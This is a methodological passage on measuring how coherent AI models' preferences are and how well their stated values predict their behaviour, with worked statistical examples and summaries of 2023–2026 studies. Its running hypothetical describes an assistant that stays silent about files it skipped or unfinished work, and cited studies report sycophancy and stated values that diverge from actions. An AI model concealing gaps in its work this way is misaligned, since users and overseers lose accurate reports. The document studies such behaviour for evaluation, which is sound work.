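The best-known result from these fitted scores is Mazeika and colleagues' calculation that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this finding depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, its answers again favoured some countries over others. When they used a five-point scale that included "No preference", GPT-4o chose that option for every pair.

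Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers result largely from how the evaluator asks. In other tests on five models, they reversed the order of the answer options in an opinion survey or asked for full-text answers instead of numbers. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

The test on lives covers only one model and one subject, and it averages ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. The model may also have given a neutral answer because it learned in training to do so on sensitive questions. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o might deny any preference between countries if asked directly. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, and neither shows what GPT-4o would do if it had to favour one group in a real situation.

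Forced choices are a problem for coherence scores because they turn ties into a ranking. A system that is indifferent to nationality but breaks every tie in favour of the country with the shorter name will look perfectly coherent. Evaluators can offer a neutral option, but a system that always answers "no preference" will also look perfectly coherent, because it never produces a cycle. Evaluators can therefore report how often the system uses the neutral option and calculate the cycle rate only from sets without neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also widens the choice of answers, because forced binary choices are sensitive to framing and generalise poorly.

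### Replications and replies from 2026

The good fit has held up on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the method with seven models and four types of outcome, including saving lives in different countries and adopting various policies. Held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 over the 28 combinations of model and outcome type and never fell below 0.889.

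The link with capability also appears when models have to do what they choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models pick one of two questions and then answer it, or pick one of two work tasks and then begin it. More capable models had fewer cycles. But several models had a strong position bias, which produces cycles when the options are placed in random order, as they were in this study. If the affected models were mostly the less capable ones, position bias would explain part of the trend.

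Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a ranking extends to new outcomes. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had a model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A coherent system should choose an outcome at least as often when it becomes more attractive, so the score is the share of seven-step curves in which the choice rate never falls.

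| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering made models of every size more coherent, but the largest model was less coherent than the middle one. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. Their score is strict, because a single lost trial out of 20 can make a curve fall. But a system that always picks the first option still passes, because it wins exactly half the trials at every step and its curve stays flat. They therefore also measure whether the curves rise overall.

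This result is compatible with the high accuracy in the earlier studies, which predicted choices between new pairs of outcomes already in the ranking. The seven-step test is harder and adds outcomes that differ only slightly from one another. An evaluator needs this test to learn how a system will treat unfamiliar options.

### One noisy ranking or several rankings

Cycles can appear even when every single run follows a proper ranking. Suppose the assistant uses each of these rankings in a third of its runs:

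| Share of runs | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Summary | Figures | Tables |
| 1/3 | Figures | Tables | Summary |
| 1/3 | Tables | Summary | Figures |

Over all runs, the system picks the summary over the figures, the figures over the tables, and the tables over the summary, each two-thirds of the time. The same kind of cycle can occur when people vote, as the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

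*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for such mixtures in seven open models. The models compared 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, moral dilemmas about a runaway car, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. The test uses a rule called strong stochastic transitivity, under which a system that usually picks A over B and B over C must pick A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. In the earlier example, the assistant should pick the summary over the tables in at least 73% of runs, so 11 out of 20 breaks the rule even though the held-out prediction counts as correct. A model can therefore have high held-out accuracy and still fail this test.

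Nearly every combination of model and task broke the rule more than noise around a single ranking could explain, and fixing the prompt and the order of the options did not remove the effect. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

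The test assumes every option has the same noise. The model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, so its predictions can break the rule without forming a cycle. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 8.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the model predicts that the system picks B over C 84% of the time but A over C only 75% of the time. The model still can't produce a cycle in the more common choices from each pair, so it can't explain the cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

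A mixture of rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains for half-lives and moral dilemmas. Some mixtures reflect confusion about facts rather than competing values. For example, Denver is nineteenth by population, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two rankings that together accounted for 41% of the weight, and forty-first in its main ranking.

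The number of rankings is uncertain. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, and some estimates for real models are close to five. For Gemma 4 31B, a single ranking was enough in three of the four areas, so a statistically clear violation can be too small to matter. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise shared between items could look like a mixture.

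A system passes a more lenient test if it agrees with some ranking at least half the time on every pair. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies this standard and a stricter one to judgements about which of two moral principles is worse to violate. The assistant that picks the summary over the tables in 11 of 20 runs would pass the lenient test. An evaluator should choose the standard based on how the result will be used. The lenient test is enough if a developer only needs to know which part the assistant usually finishes first.

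### Afriat's efficiency index

Economists also measure how well a buyer's purchases fit together. If a buyer chooses one bundle of goods when another is cheaper, the purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle. The buyer's choices conflict if these preferences form a cycle. Sydney Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the conflict is.

Suppose a system buys tea and coffee at two sets of prices:

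| Price of tea, coffee | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the bundle bought at the other prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2 tea, 4 coffee | 10 | 8 |
| 2, 1 | 4 tea, 2 coffee | 10 | 8 |

Each time, the system bought more of whichever drink was more expensive, although the other bundle would have cost 2 less. Its purchases therefore imply that it prefers each bundle to the other, which is a contradiction.

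To calculate the index, the evaluator shrinks every budget by the same proportion until the contradiction disappears. At 90% of the budget, or 9, the other bundle is still cheaper in both cases. At 80%, or 8, it costs exactly the budgeted amount, so the purchases no longer show a strict preference and the index is 0.8. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defines the index as the upper limit of the proportions that leave no contradiction. Under the interpretation in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2023), the buyer chooses as if 20% of the income were missing. An index of 1 means one ranking of bundles can explain every purchase.

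Researchers have given language models the same kind of test. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) had GPT make sets of 25 budget decisions and reported that its choices were highly rational. The test was hard to pass by luck, because 99.9% of simulated buyers who chose at random contradicted themselves. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that the GPT and DeepSeek models it tested scored higher than the Llama and Qwen models. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) adapted the index to moral questions by repeating a survey with different but overlapping sets of answers.

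A system can score high without weighing its options carefully. A system that spends everything on tea buys 10 units at the first prices and 5 at the second. It never contradicts itself, since it could not have afforded 10 units at the second prices, so its index is 1. A system that always spends half its money on each drink also scores 1, because each of its bundles would have cost 12.5 at the other prices, which is over budget. Comparing a system with random buyers does not expose such rules. An evaluator can instead add a fact that should change the purchase, such as that the user is allergic to tea, and check whether the system responds.

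The index also depends on the budgets. If one budget allows everything that another does and more, a buyer who always spends the full amount can't produce a contradiction between the two. Evaluators should therefore compare systems only on identical budgets. Even then, a higher index does not always mean steadier preferences. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) gives an example in which the index rises as the buyer's preferences become less stable.

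### Probabilities and sure losses

Probabilities have to fit together as well. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.6 that it will finish every file and, in a separate conversation, a probability of 0.5 that it will leave at least one unfinished. Exactly one of these will happen, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1.

We can measure the error in money by treating each probability as the price of a bet. If a ticket pays $1 when an event happens, someone who gives the event a probability of 0.6 should consider $0.60 a fair price. The assistant would therefore pay $0.60 for a ticket on finishing and $0.50 for a ticket on not finishing. It pays $1.10 in total and gets back $1, so it loses $0.10 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

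The loss doubles if the tickets pay $2, even though the probabilities are no less coherent. A measure of incoherence therefore has to divide the loss by the size of the bets, which can be defined in several ways. The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld developed measures of this kind. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel discusses another approach, which is to measure how far the probabilities are from the nearest coherent ones.

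The choice can reverse a comparison between two assistants. Suppose assistant A gives the probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 from the example. Assistant B gives a probability of 0.40 to finishing every file, 0.40 to missing one and 0.32 to missing several. B's sure loss on $1 tickets is $0.12.

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B | More incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure loss | 0.10 | 0.12 | B |
| Loss ÷ total face value of the tickets | 0.10/2 = 0.050 | 0.12/3 = 0.040 | A |
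| Loss ÷ total price paid | 0.10/1.10 = 0.091 | 0.12/1.12 = 0.107 | B |
| Loss ÷ amount the seller risks | 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 | 0.12/1.88 = 0.064 | A |
| Straight-line distance to the nearest coherent probabilities | 0.071 | 0.069 | A |

The amount the seller risks is the $1 payout minus the price, summed over all the tickets. Any of these measures is acceptable, but an evaluator has to pick one before seeing the results and use it for every system.

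### Checking forecasts against each other

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (late 2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues used the betting idea to score forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. They built groups of related questions and checked the forecasts against ten rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1. Similarly, the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q if P happens, must equal the probability that both happen.

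Paleka and colleagues treat a system's probabilities as prices in a market that a trader can move. A trader who moves a price from p to q earns log q − log p if the event happens and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. If the system gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5, the trader moves the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45 and earns 0.01 whatever happens. They use 0.01 as the threshold for failing a check.

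The logarithm makes errors near 0 and 1 count for more. Probabilities of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its opposite also have a total that is off from 1 by 0.10, but the guaranteed profit is 0.057, more than five times as much. This makes sense because 0.01 and 0.11 are very different estimates of a risk, while 0.5 and 0.6 are fairly similar.

The study tested eight models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, some with different prompting methods. It compared their consistency with their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). More consistent forecasters were more accurate. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some rules, including the one for conditional probabilities, but consistency on other rules was only weakly related to accuracy.

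Passing a rule is weaker evidence of knowledge if a constant answer can satisfy it. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes seven of the ten rules, including the one for opposites, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. It fails the rule for conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. Its Brier score is always 0.25, and Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that scored worse than this.

In tests by Paleka and colleagues, making forecasts more consistent did not make them more accurate. They built a forecaster that generated related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the profit a trader could make from inconsistencies between them. It became more consistent on the rules it was optimised for, but not on the others, and its Brier score didn't improve. They also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that will be settled by 2028, so researchers can compare the consistency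 of later models with their eventual accuracy.

In 2026, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues) extended such checks from probabilities to amounts of money. It gave six models a description of a user's wishes and asked what the user would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. Suppose two flights each cost $250, and a model estimates that the user would pay at most $300 for one and $380 for the other. When asked how much the price of the better flight could rise before the user stopped preferring it, the model should answer $80. If it answers $30, the two methods differ by $50, even though they rank the flights the same way and the preferences contain no cycle.

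Ford and colleagues found large gaps of this kind, especially between questions about one item and questions about two. They averaged repeated answers and allowed for the remaining noise, so chance does not explain the gaps. Their test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user at every price. An assistant that bids on the user's behalf needs consistent dollar amounts, though one that only ranks flights may not.

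### Coherent rankings and behaviour outside the test

A high coherence score means that a single ranking fits the assistant's choices among the options the evaluator offered, but that ranking can still be bad. For example, an assistant might always choose finishing quickly over checking its work, and checking its work over admitting a gap. Its preferences would contain no cycles, and a random-utility model would predict its choices perfectly.

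The evidence on whether such rankings guide behaviour elsewhere is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman promised models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Independent AI judges preferred the texts written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the prompt just urged the model to do well, the judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time, so the models could produce better work and the judges could recognise it.

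## Comparing what a system says with what it does

An evaluator can ask an assistant in seconds whether it reports unfinished work, but checking the answer means observing the assistant on many tasks it leaves unfinished. If the answer predicted the behaviour, evaluators could skip much of this testing. The answer is a stated preference (what a system says it values or would do), and the behaviour shows a revealed preference (what the system's choices in concrete situations imply it favours).

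### From a question to a score

The evaluator starts with a question about one specific behaviour. "Are you honest?" is too broad, because an assistant can be truthful about facts and still not mention the files it skipped. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) follows a convention from social psychology in which each question names a target, an action, a context and a time. For example, the evaluator could ask the assistant, "The next time you review a set of files and leave one unread, how likely are you to name it in your closing message?" The evaluator asks this in several wordings, each in a new conversation, and averages the answers.

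The evaluator then observes the behaviour in separate conversations, with the same model, system prompt, tools and temperature but without the question. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) recommends a fresh session for every prompt, because a model's earlier answer in the same chat can influence its later choices.

Next, the evaluator pairs each statement with the runs it describes and scores the pairs. Suppose the assistant predicts that it will disclose unfinished work in 0.9 of file reviews, 0.7 of travel bookings and 0.5 of programming tasks. Its actual rates are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. At least four scores are in common use:

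- The agreement rate turns each number into a yes or no and counts the matches. If 0.5 or more counts as yes, the assistant says yes three times but acts accordingly only in file review, so the rate is 1/3.
- The mean gap is the average distance between statement and behaviour, here 0.4.
- The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line. It is 1, because the statements and the rates fall by the same amounts from one kind of task to the next.
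- The rank correlation compares only the order of the numbers, and it is also 1.

The table compares this assistant (A) with three others.

| Assistant | Says | Does | Agreement rate | Mean gap | Pearson | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.07 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| C | 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
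| D | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

Assistant D's statements match its behaviour exactly, but the correlation between them is undefined because neither varies. Assistant B has the worst possible correlation, −1, even though none of its statements is off by more than 0.1.

A user who relies on the assistant's word needs the gap between its statements and its behaviour to be small, but a developer who wants to know where disclosure is weakest can use a high correlation between the two, even if every statement is too optimistic. Assistant A's statements would mislead a user, but a developer who knew that each was 0.4 too high could subtract that amount and predict the behaviour exactly.

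The mean gap is too high when there are few runs. If an assistant correctly states a rate of 0.7, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.08 over 20 runs and about 0.04 over 100. The signed gap, which is the stated rate minus the observed rate, doesn't have this bias, and it also shows whether the stated rate is too high or too low. But opposite errors cancel, which is why Assistant B's signed gap is 0. Evaluators should therefore report both measures.

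### Scores that weigh the same gap differently

Gu and colleagues asked models 23 general questions in ten paraphrases each, then gave them concrete choices that put the same principles to the test. The mean gap between the general and the concrete answers was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. For a stated probability q and a revealed probability p, it is

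p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Assistant A's three gaps are all 0.4, but their divergences are 0.51, 0.34 and 0.37. The divergence grows quickly when the stated probability is close to 0 or 1, and it is infinite if the system says "always" and then makes a single exception.

GPT-4.1's average divergence was 0.697 and Gemini's was 0.424. Gu and colleagues conclude that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more deeply than Gemini's, but the gap and the divergence are calculated from the same answers, and neither measures internal reasoning. GPT-4.1 may have given more one-sided answers to the general questions. The divergence also depends on how zeros are handled. On one item, GPT-4.1's stated and revealed preferences were opposites, which should make the divergence infinite, but the published value is 2.514. The mean gap avoids this problem and is easier to interpret.

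Some of the deviations may also come from poor matching between the general questions and the specific choices. GPT-4.1 said it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but declined to steer a car into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, though someone who accepts one death to save five people has not agreed to two. Another general question asks whether people in general put looks before money when they choose a partner, while the matching choices require the model to answer as one person, "Peter" or "Kate".

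GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner for Peter and the richer one for Kate, though only the names and genders in the prompts differed. A direct question would probably have missed this difference. When asked to explain the choice for Kate, the model cited compatibility and didn't mention gender. Evaluators therefore have to test a model's explanation of its choice like any other statement it makes.

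### Agreement when most answers are alike

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) presents ValueActionLens, a test that covers 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 scenarios. Each scenario, such as health in Nigeria, combines one of 11 topics with one of 12 countries. A model first rates how far it agrees with a value in that scenario. In a separate task, it chooses between two written actions, one that expresses the value and one that goes against it. Both tasks use eight versions of the prompt.

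The study's main score is F1 for "disagree" answers. It equals twice the number of pairs in which both answers are "disagree", divided by the sum of that doubled number and the number of mismatches. Pairs in which both answers are "agree" don't count. GPT-4o-mini had the best F1, 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo the worst, 0.179. Shen and colleagues describe such gaps as alarming.

However, GPT-4o-mini's two answers differed in only 15.48% of the 7,392 pairs. Its F1 is low because the study's F1 counts only matching "disagree" answers, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with most values. The published figures imply roughly 740 pairs with two "disagree" answers and 5,500 with two "agree" answers. If the study had applied F1 to "agree" answers instead, GPT-4o-mini would have scored about 0.91.

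The plain agreement rate of 84.5%, by contrast, overstates consistency because it includes matches that occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for these matches, is about 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-3.5-turbo's statements were therefore weak predictors of its choices, even though the two matched in about 81% of pairs.

F1 can also rank models differently from the mismatch rate. GPT-4o had fewer mismatches than GPT-4o-mini (14.25%), but a lower F1 in 11 of the 12 countries. For several models, F1 was lower in African and Asian settings than in North American and European ones. Some of that difference may come from how often the models disagreed with values in each setting, so an evaluator should compare the mismatch rates before concluding that a model's actions match its stated values less well in Nigeria than in Canada.

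Shen and colleagues also calculate the gap for each value and rank the values by it. For GPT-4o-mini, "choosing own goals" had the largest gap in the Philippines but a small one in the United States. This ranking is more useful to a developer than the overall score because it shows which statements to distrust and in which countries.

### Broad traits and specific intentions

Many studies of models' self-reports use the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits such as openness and conscientiousness. Even in people, broad traits predict particular acts poorly, as Mischel argued. A person's intention to do a specific thing is a better predictor, and its average correlation with behaviour is about 0.47.

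Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether the same is true of language models. They gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 a standard Big Five questionnaire and another based on psychologist Icek Ajzen's 1991 theory of planned behaviour. The second questionnaire asks about the intention to act in a specific way and three things that shape it: attitude to the act, pressure to perform it and sense of control over it. The models then did four tasks.

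| Task | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many cards to turn over in a game with rewards and penalties |
| Sycophancy | Answers moral dilemmas, sees an opposing opinion and answers again |
| Honesty | Answers factual questions, rates its confidence and later rates it again |
| Implicit bias | Takes a word-association test for stereotypes |

For each task, the specific questionnaire described one of two policies, which in the card game were avoiding losses and seeking gains. Neither the questionnaires nor the tasks included an instruction to be consistent. Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model with 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt. With two policies, this gave about 54 pairs of statement and behaviour for each correlation. They calculated the correlations within each model and averaged them across models.

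| Task | Broad traits, same session | Specific questionnaire, same session | Specific questionnaire, separate sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.07 | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.06 | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | +0.06 | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.03 | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In a shared session, the specific questionnaire had an average correlation of +0.40 with behaviour over the first three tasks, which is within the human range. The broad Big Five traits predicted almost nothing. Only 3 of their 88 correlations were statistically significant, and two of those had the wrong sign. Careless answering does not explain this, because the Big Five answers were fairly stable from item to item.

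Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the specific questionnaire. Unlike the Big Five items, its items describe a policy that the model can then follow in the same conversation. The figure for sycophancy is also the better of two. It uses the model's stated intention, while pressure to conform, the theory's main measure for this task, had a correlation of only +0.19.

On implicit bias, the models gave more stereotyped responses when they stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training taught the models to express unbiased intentions but left the underlying associations in place. An evaluator who trusted these statements would have picked the wrong settings as the least biased.

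### Moving the question to another session

When the questionnaire and the task were given in separate sessions, most of the correlation for honesty remained, but the correlation for sycophancy disappeared. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation across the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5's correlation fell from +0.75 to +0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from +0.38 to +0.66. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from +0.72, one of the highest in the shared session, to −0.14.

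To find out why, Kocielnik and colleagues compared each model's statements in the two kinds of session, and did the same for its behaviour. Statements about sycophancy were fairly stable, with a correlation of +0.59, but sycophantic behaviour was not (−0.02). Behaviour on the bias test was almost perfectly correlated (+0.98), and honesty was in between (+0.45).

They explain these results with two mechanisms. The first is a shared cause. Training can shape both what a model says and what it does, so the two can match without either affecting the other. This link survives when the evaluator asks the question in another session. The second is priming, in which the questionnaire and the model's answers stay in the conversation and influence what the model does next. This link disappears when the evaluator removes the questionnaire.

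The sycophancy results show priming clearly. With no questionnaire, the models gave in to the opposing opinion 55% of the time. They gave in 43% of the time after a questionnaire about deferring when uncertain, and never after one about relying on independent judgement. The Big Five questionnaire mentions neither policy, but it lowered the rate to 17% and raised the average number of cards turned over in the risk game from 8.9 to 13.2. Any questionnaire in the conversation can therefore change the behaviour the evaluator wants to predict.

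To judge which mechanism dominates, Kocielnik and colleagues measured how far the statements and the behaviour each moved, in standard deviations, after a switch from one policy to the other. They then divided the shift in statements by the shift in behaviour.

| Task | Shift in statements | Shift in behaviour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.92 | 7.50 | 0.12 |
| Risk-taking | 1.61 | 2.86 | 0.56 |
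| Honesty | 4.67 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| Implicit bias | 2.98 | 0.73 | 4.07 |

They interpret a ratio below 1 as priming and a ratio above 1 as a sign of stable dispositions. Ranking the four tasks by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by the strength of their correlations in separate sessions, ignoring sign. But four tasks is a small sample, and a high ratio shows only that the questionnaire barely changes the behaviour, not that training produced both the statement and the act.

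The evidence for a shared cause is weaker than the average correlation for honesty suggests. Three models had correlations of +0.86 or more in separate sessions, which raised the average to +0.53, while seven others were at +0.15 or below. An evaluator can't assume that a new model will have a high correlation.

Most of the same-session correlations also reflect a single change, from one policy to the other. On every task except risk-taking, the results form two clusters, one for each policy. A high correlation then means that statements and behaviour both changed when the policy changed, not that slightly stronger intentions went with slightly stronger behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues checked this by correlating the change in statements with the change in behaviour. The correlation fell to −0.02 for sycophancy and rose to +0.46 for risk-taking. The check is not valid for honesty, because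 the two honesty policies are not opposites.

An evaluator can measure priming by observing the behaviour both with and without first asking the assistant about it. Suppose the assistant says it will disclose unfinished work 95% of the time, but does so in 90% of runs when the question comes first and in 60% when nobody has asked. The gap between what it says and what it does is 5 percentage points in a shared session and 35 in separate ones, and asking the question raises disclosure by 30 points. The larger gap is the relevant one for most users, who never ask, while the smaller one applies to a user who starts with "Will you tell me if you skip anything?"

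### Giving the model a persona

The small changes in temperature, seed and system prompt may not give a model enough of an identity to persist from one session to the next. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with 30 short character descriptions in the system prompt, such as "A former Olympic discus thrower".

The personas made the models' stated intentions more consistent between the two kinds of session. The correlation rose from +0.53 to +0.67, and for openness it rose from +0.01 to +0.61. The correlation between stated intentions and behaviour did not improve in the same way. In separate sessions, it rose only from −0.07 to +0.09 for sycophancy and fell from +0.53 to +0.38 for honesty. None of the nine models that had lost this correlation regained it, and it weakened in the two that had kept it.

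A company that gives its assistant a distinctive character may get distinctive, repeatable self-descriptions without a matching change in behaviour. An evaluator who tested only the self-descriptions would judge the character a success.

### When the answer is "it depends"

Forcing a model to choose when it has no firm preference can distort the measured match between its words and actions, just as it distorts coherence scores. *Mind the Gap* measures this effect in 24 models.

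The study ranked each model's stated preferences by having it compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. To rank the revealed preferences, it had the model choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, with each action supported by one or more of the values. It then converted these choices into a ranking using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The score is the correlation between the two rankings. Models could also answer "equal" or "depends", but the study excluded these neutral answers from the rankings.

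| Neutral answers allowed | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Correlations vary widely between models |
| For stated preferences only | Correlations are markedly higher |
| For both | Many correlations are near zero or negative |

Llama 3.1 405B, for example, rose from about 0.2 with no neutral answers to about 0.7 with neutral answers in the stated part only.

Dropping neutral answers can raise the correlation. For example, suppose the assistant's behaviour ranks four aims in the order accuracy, candour, speed, brevity, but when asked, it states a firm preference on only two of the six pairs.

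| Pair | Two options only | "Depends" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or speed | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| Candour or brevity | Candour | Candour |
| Accuracy or candour | Candour | Depends |
| Accuracy or brevity | Brevity | Depends |
| Candour or speed | Speed | Depends |
| Speed or brevity | Speed | Depends |

When the assistant has to pick one of two options, candour and speed each win two of their three comparisons, accuracy and brevity each win one, and the rank correlation with behaviour is 0. When it can also answer neutrally and the evaluator drops its four neutral answers, accuracy and candour win all their remaining comparisons, speed and brevity lose all of theirs, and the correlation is 0.89. The assistant's firm opinions are the same in both cases, so the correlation changes only because its arbitrary picks have been removed.

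Dropping neutral answers from the behavioural part has the opposite effect if there are too many of them. Some models answered "equal" or "depends" in nearly every dilemma. A model that does so 98% of the time leaves only 60 of the 3,000 dilemmas for ranking 16 values. Such a ranking is mostly noise, so its correlation with the model's stated values will tend to be near zero. The near-zero results therefore show that these models rarely made a choice the score could use, not that they act against their stated values.

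The higher correlations should also be interpreted cautiously. When the study allowed neutral answers in the stated part, models used them in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons, so the score covers only about half of the comparisons for some models and far fewer for others. The study's baseline also reproduces an earlier protocol whose questions varied more in wording, so clearer questions may also explain part of the rise.

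The answer format can change whether more capable models appear more consistent. When only the stated part allowed neutral answers, more capable models had a better match between words and choices, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between capability and match over 16 models. When neither part allowed neutral answers, the correlation was −0.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Gu and colleagues had a similar problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It gave neutral replies to 84% of the general questions, even though the prompts asked for one of two answers, but it did choose a side in the concrete scenarios. They left the model out of the comparison, so their averages describe only models that give a definite answer when asked.

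As with coherence scores, evaluators should report the share of neutral answers. They can also test answers of "it depends". If the assistant says disclosure depends on whether the user is in a hurry, the evaluator can run the same unfinished tasks with hurried and unhurried users. A clear difference in disclosure rates would support the statement, and equal rates would count against it.

*Mind the Gap* also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking of values into the system prompt, with instructions to follow it strictly. The match between ranking and behavior improved modestly for a few small models but got worse for many others, including the Claude models. Reminding a model of its stated ranking therefore doesn't reliably make it follow that ranking, at least when it has 16 values to weigh.

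### Short statements and long answers

Choosing between two prepared actions is quick to score, but assistants mostly act by writing. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compares a model's short statements about values with its full replies. Its framework, VALDI, uses 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. For each one, the model first says whether the advice should encourage each of ten broad values, such as security and achievement, discourage it or stay neutral. It then writes the advice, and an automated judge labels the values in it.

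The match score is the average F1 over the three labels, which keeps one common label from dominating. GPT-4o scored 0.451 when it answered directly and 0.422 when it first reasoned in four steps. On a sample of 500 situations, three of the four models matched their statements less well after reasoning.

| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
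| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Random labels would score about 0.30. Rakshit and colleagues call the pattern pseudo-deliberation, meaning reasoning that sounds principled but doesn't make the reply match the stated values. Values such as achievement and power often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its final advice. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning made models' choices more coherent, so it may make a system's choices fit together without helping the system do what it says.

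The low scores come partly from the format. The statement covers all ten values, while a reply to someone with a problem may touch on only three. The score treats a missing value as neutral, so if the statement lists six values to encourage and the reply brings up only three of them, that counts as three mismatches, even if nothing in the reply contradicts the statement. The judge adds more errors, since its agreement with human labels was imperfect (kappa = 0.62). The comparison between direct and reasoned replies is more trustworthy than the scores themselves because both kinds of reply are scored by the same judge and rule.

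The evaluator can avoid the format problem by asking the assistant about the same behavior they observe. They can ask whether its closing message will name the unread file, and a reader can check whether each message does. The length of a message then doesn't affect its score.

A model's advice about an imagined dilemma is only indirect evidence of how it would act. The August 2026 study by Wang and colleagues tested action more directly, because the models had to start on whatever they chose. The assistant's test resembles ordinary use even more closely, because the unfinished task is real and the evaluator never presents disclosure as a choice.

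### When a self-report is worth having

Self-reports take less time and money to collect than observations of behavior. In the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, observing sycophancy once took 104 sequential calls to the model, while a questionnaire took one. The saving is larger for an agent whose tasks take hours. It may not matter much on short tasks, since the whole study cost roughly $200 for about 103,000 calls.

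Even the better correlations leave most of the variation in behaviour unexplained. A correlation of 0.53 reduces the typical prediction error by only 15% compared with always guessing the average, since √(1 − 0.53²) ≈ 0.85. A correlation of 0.67 reduces it by 26%.

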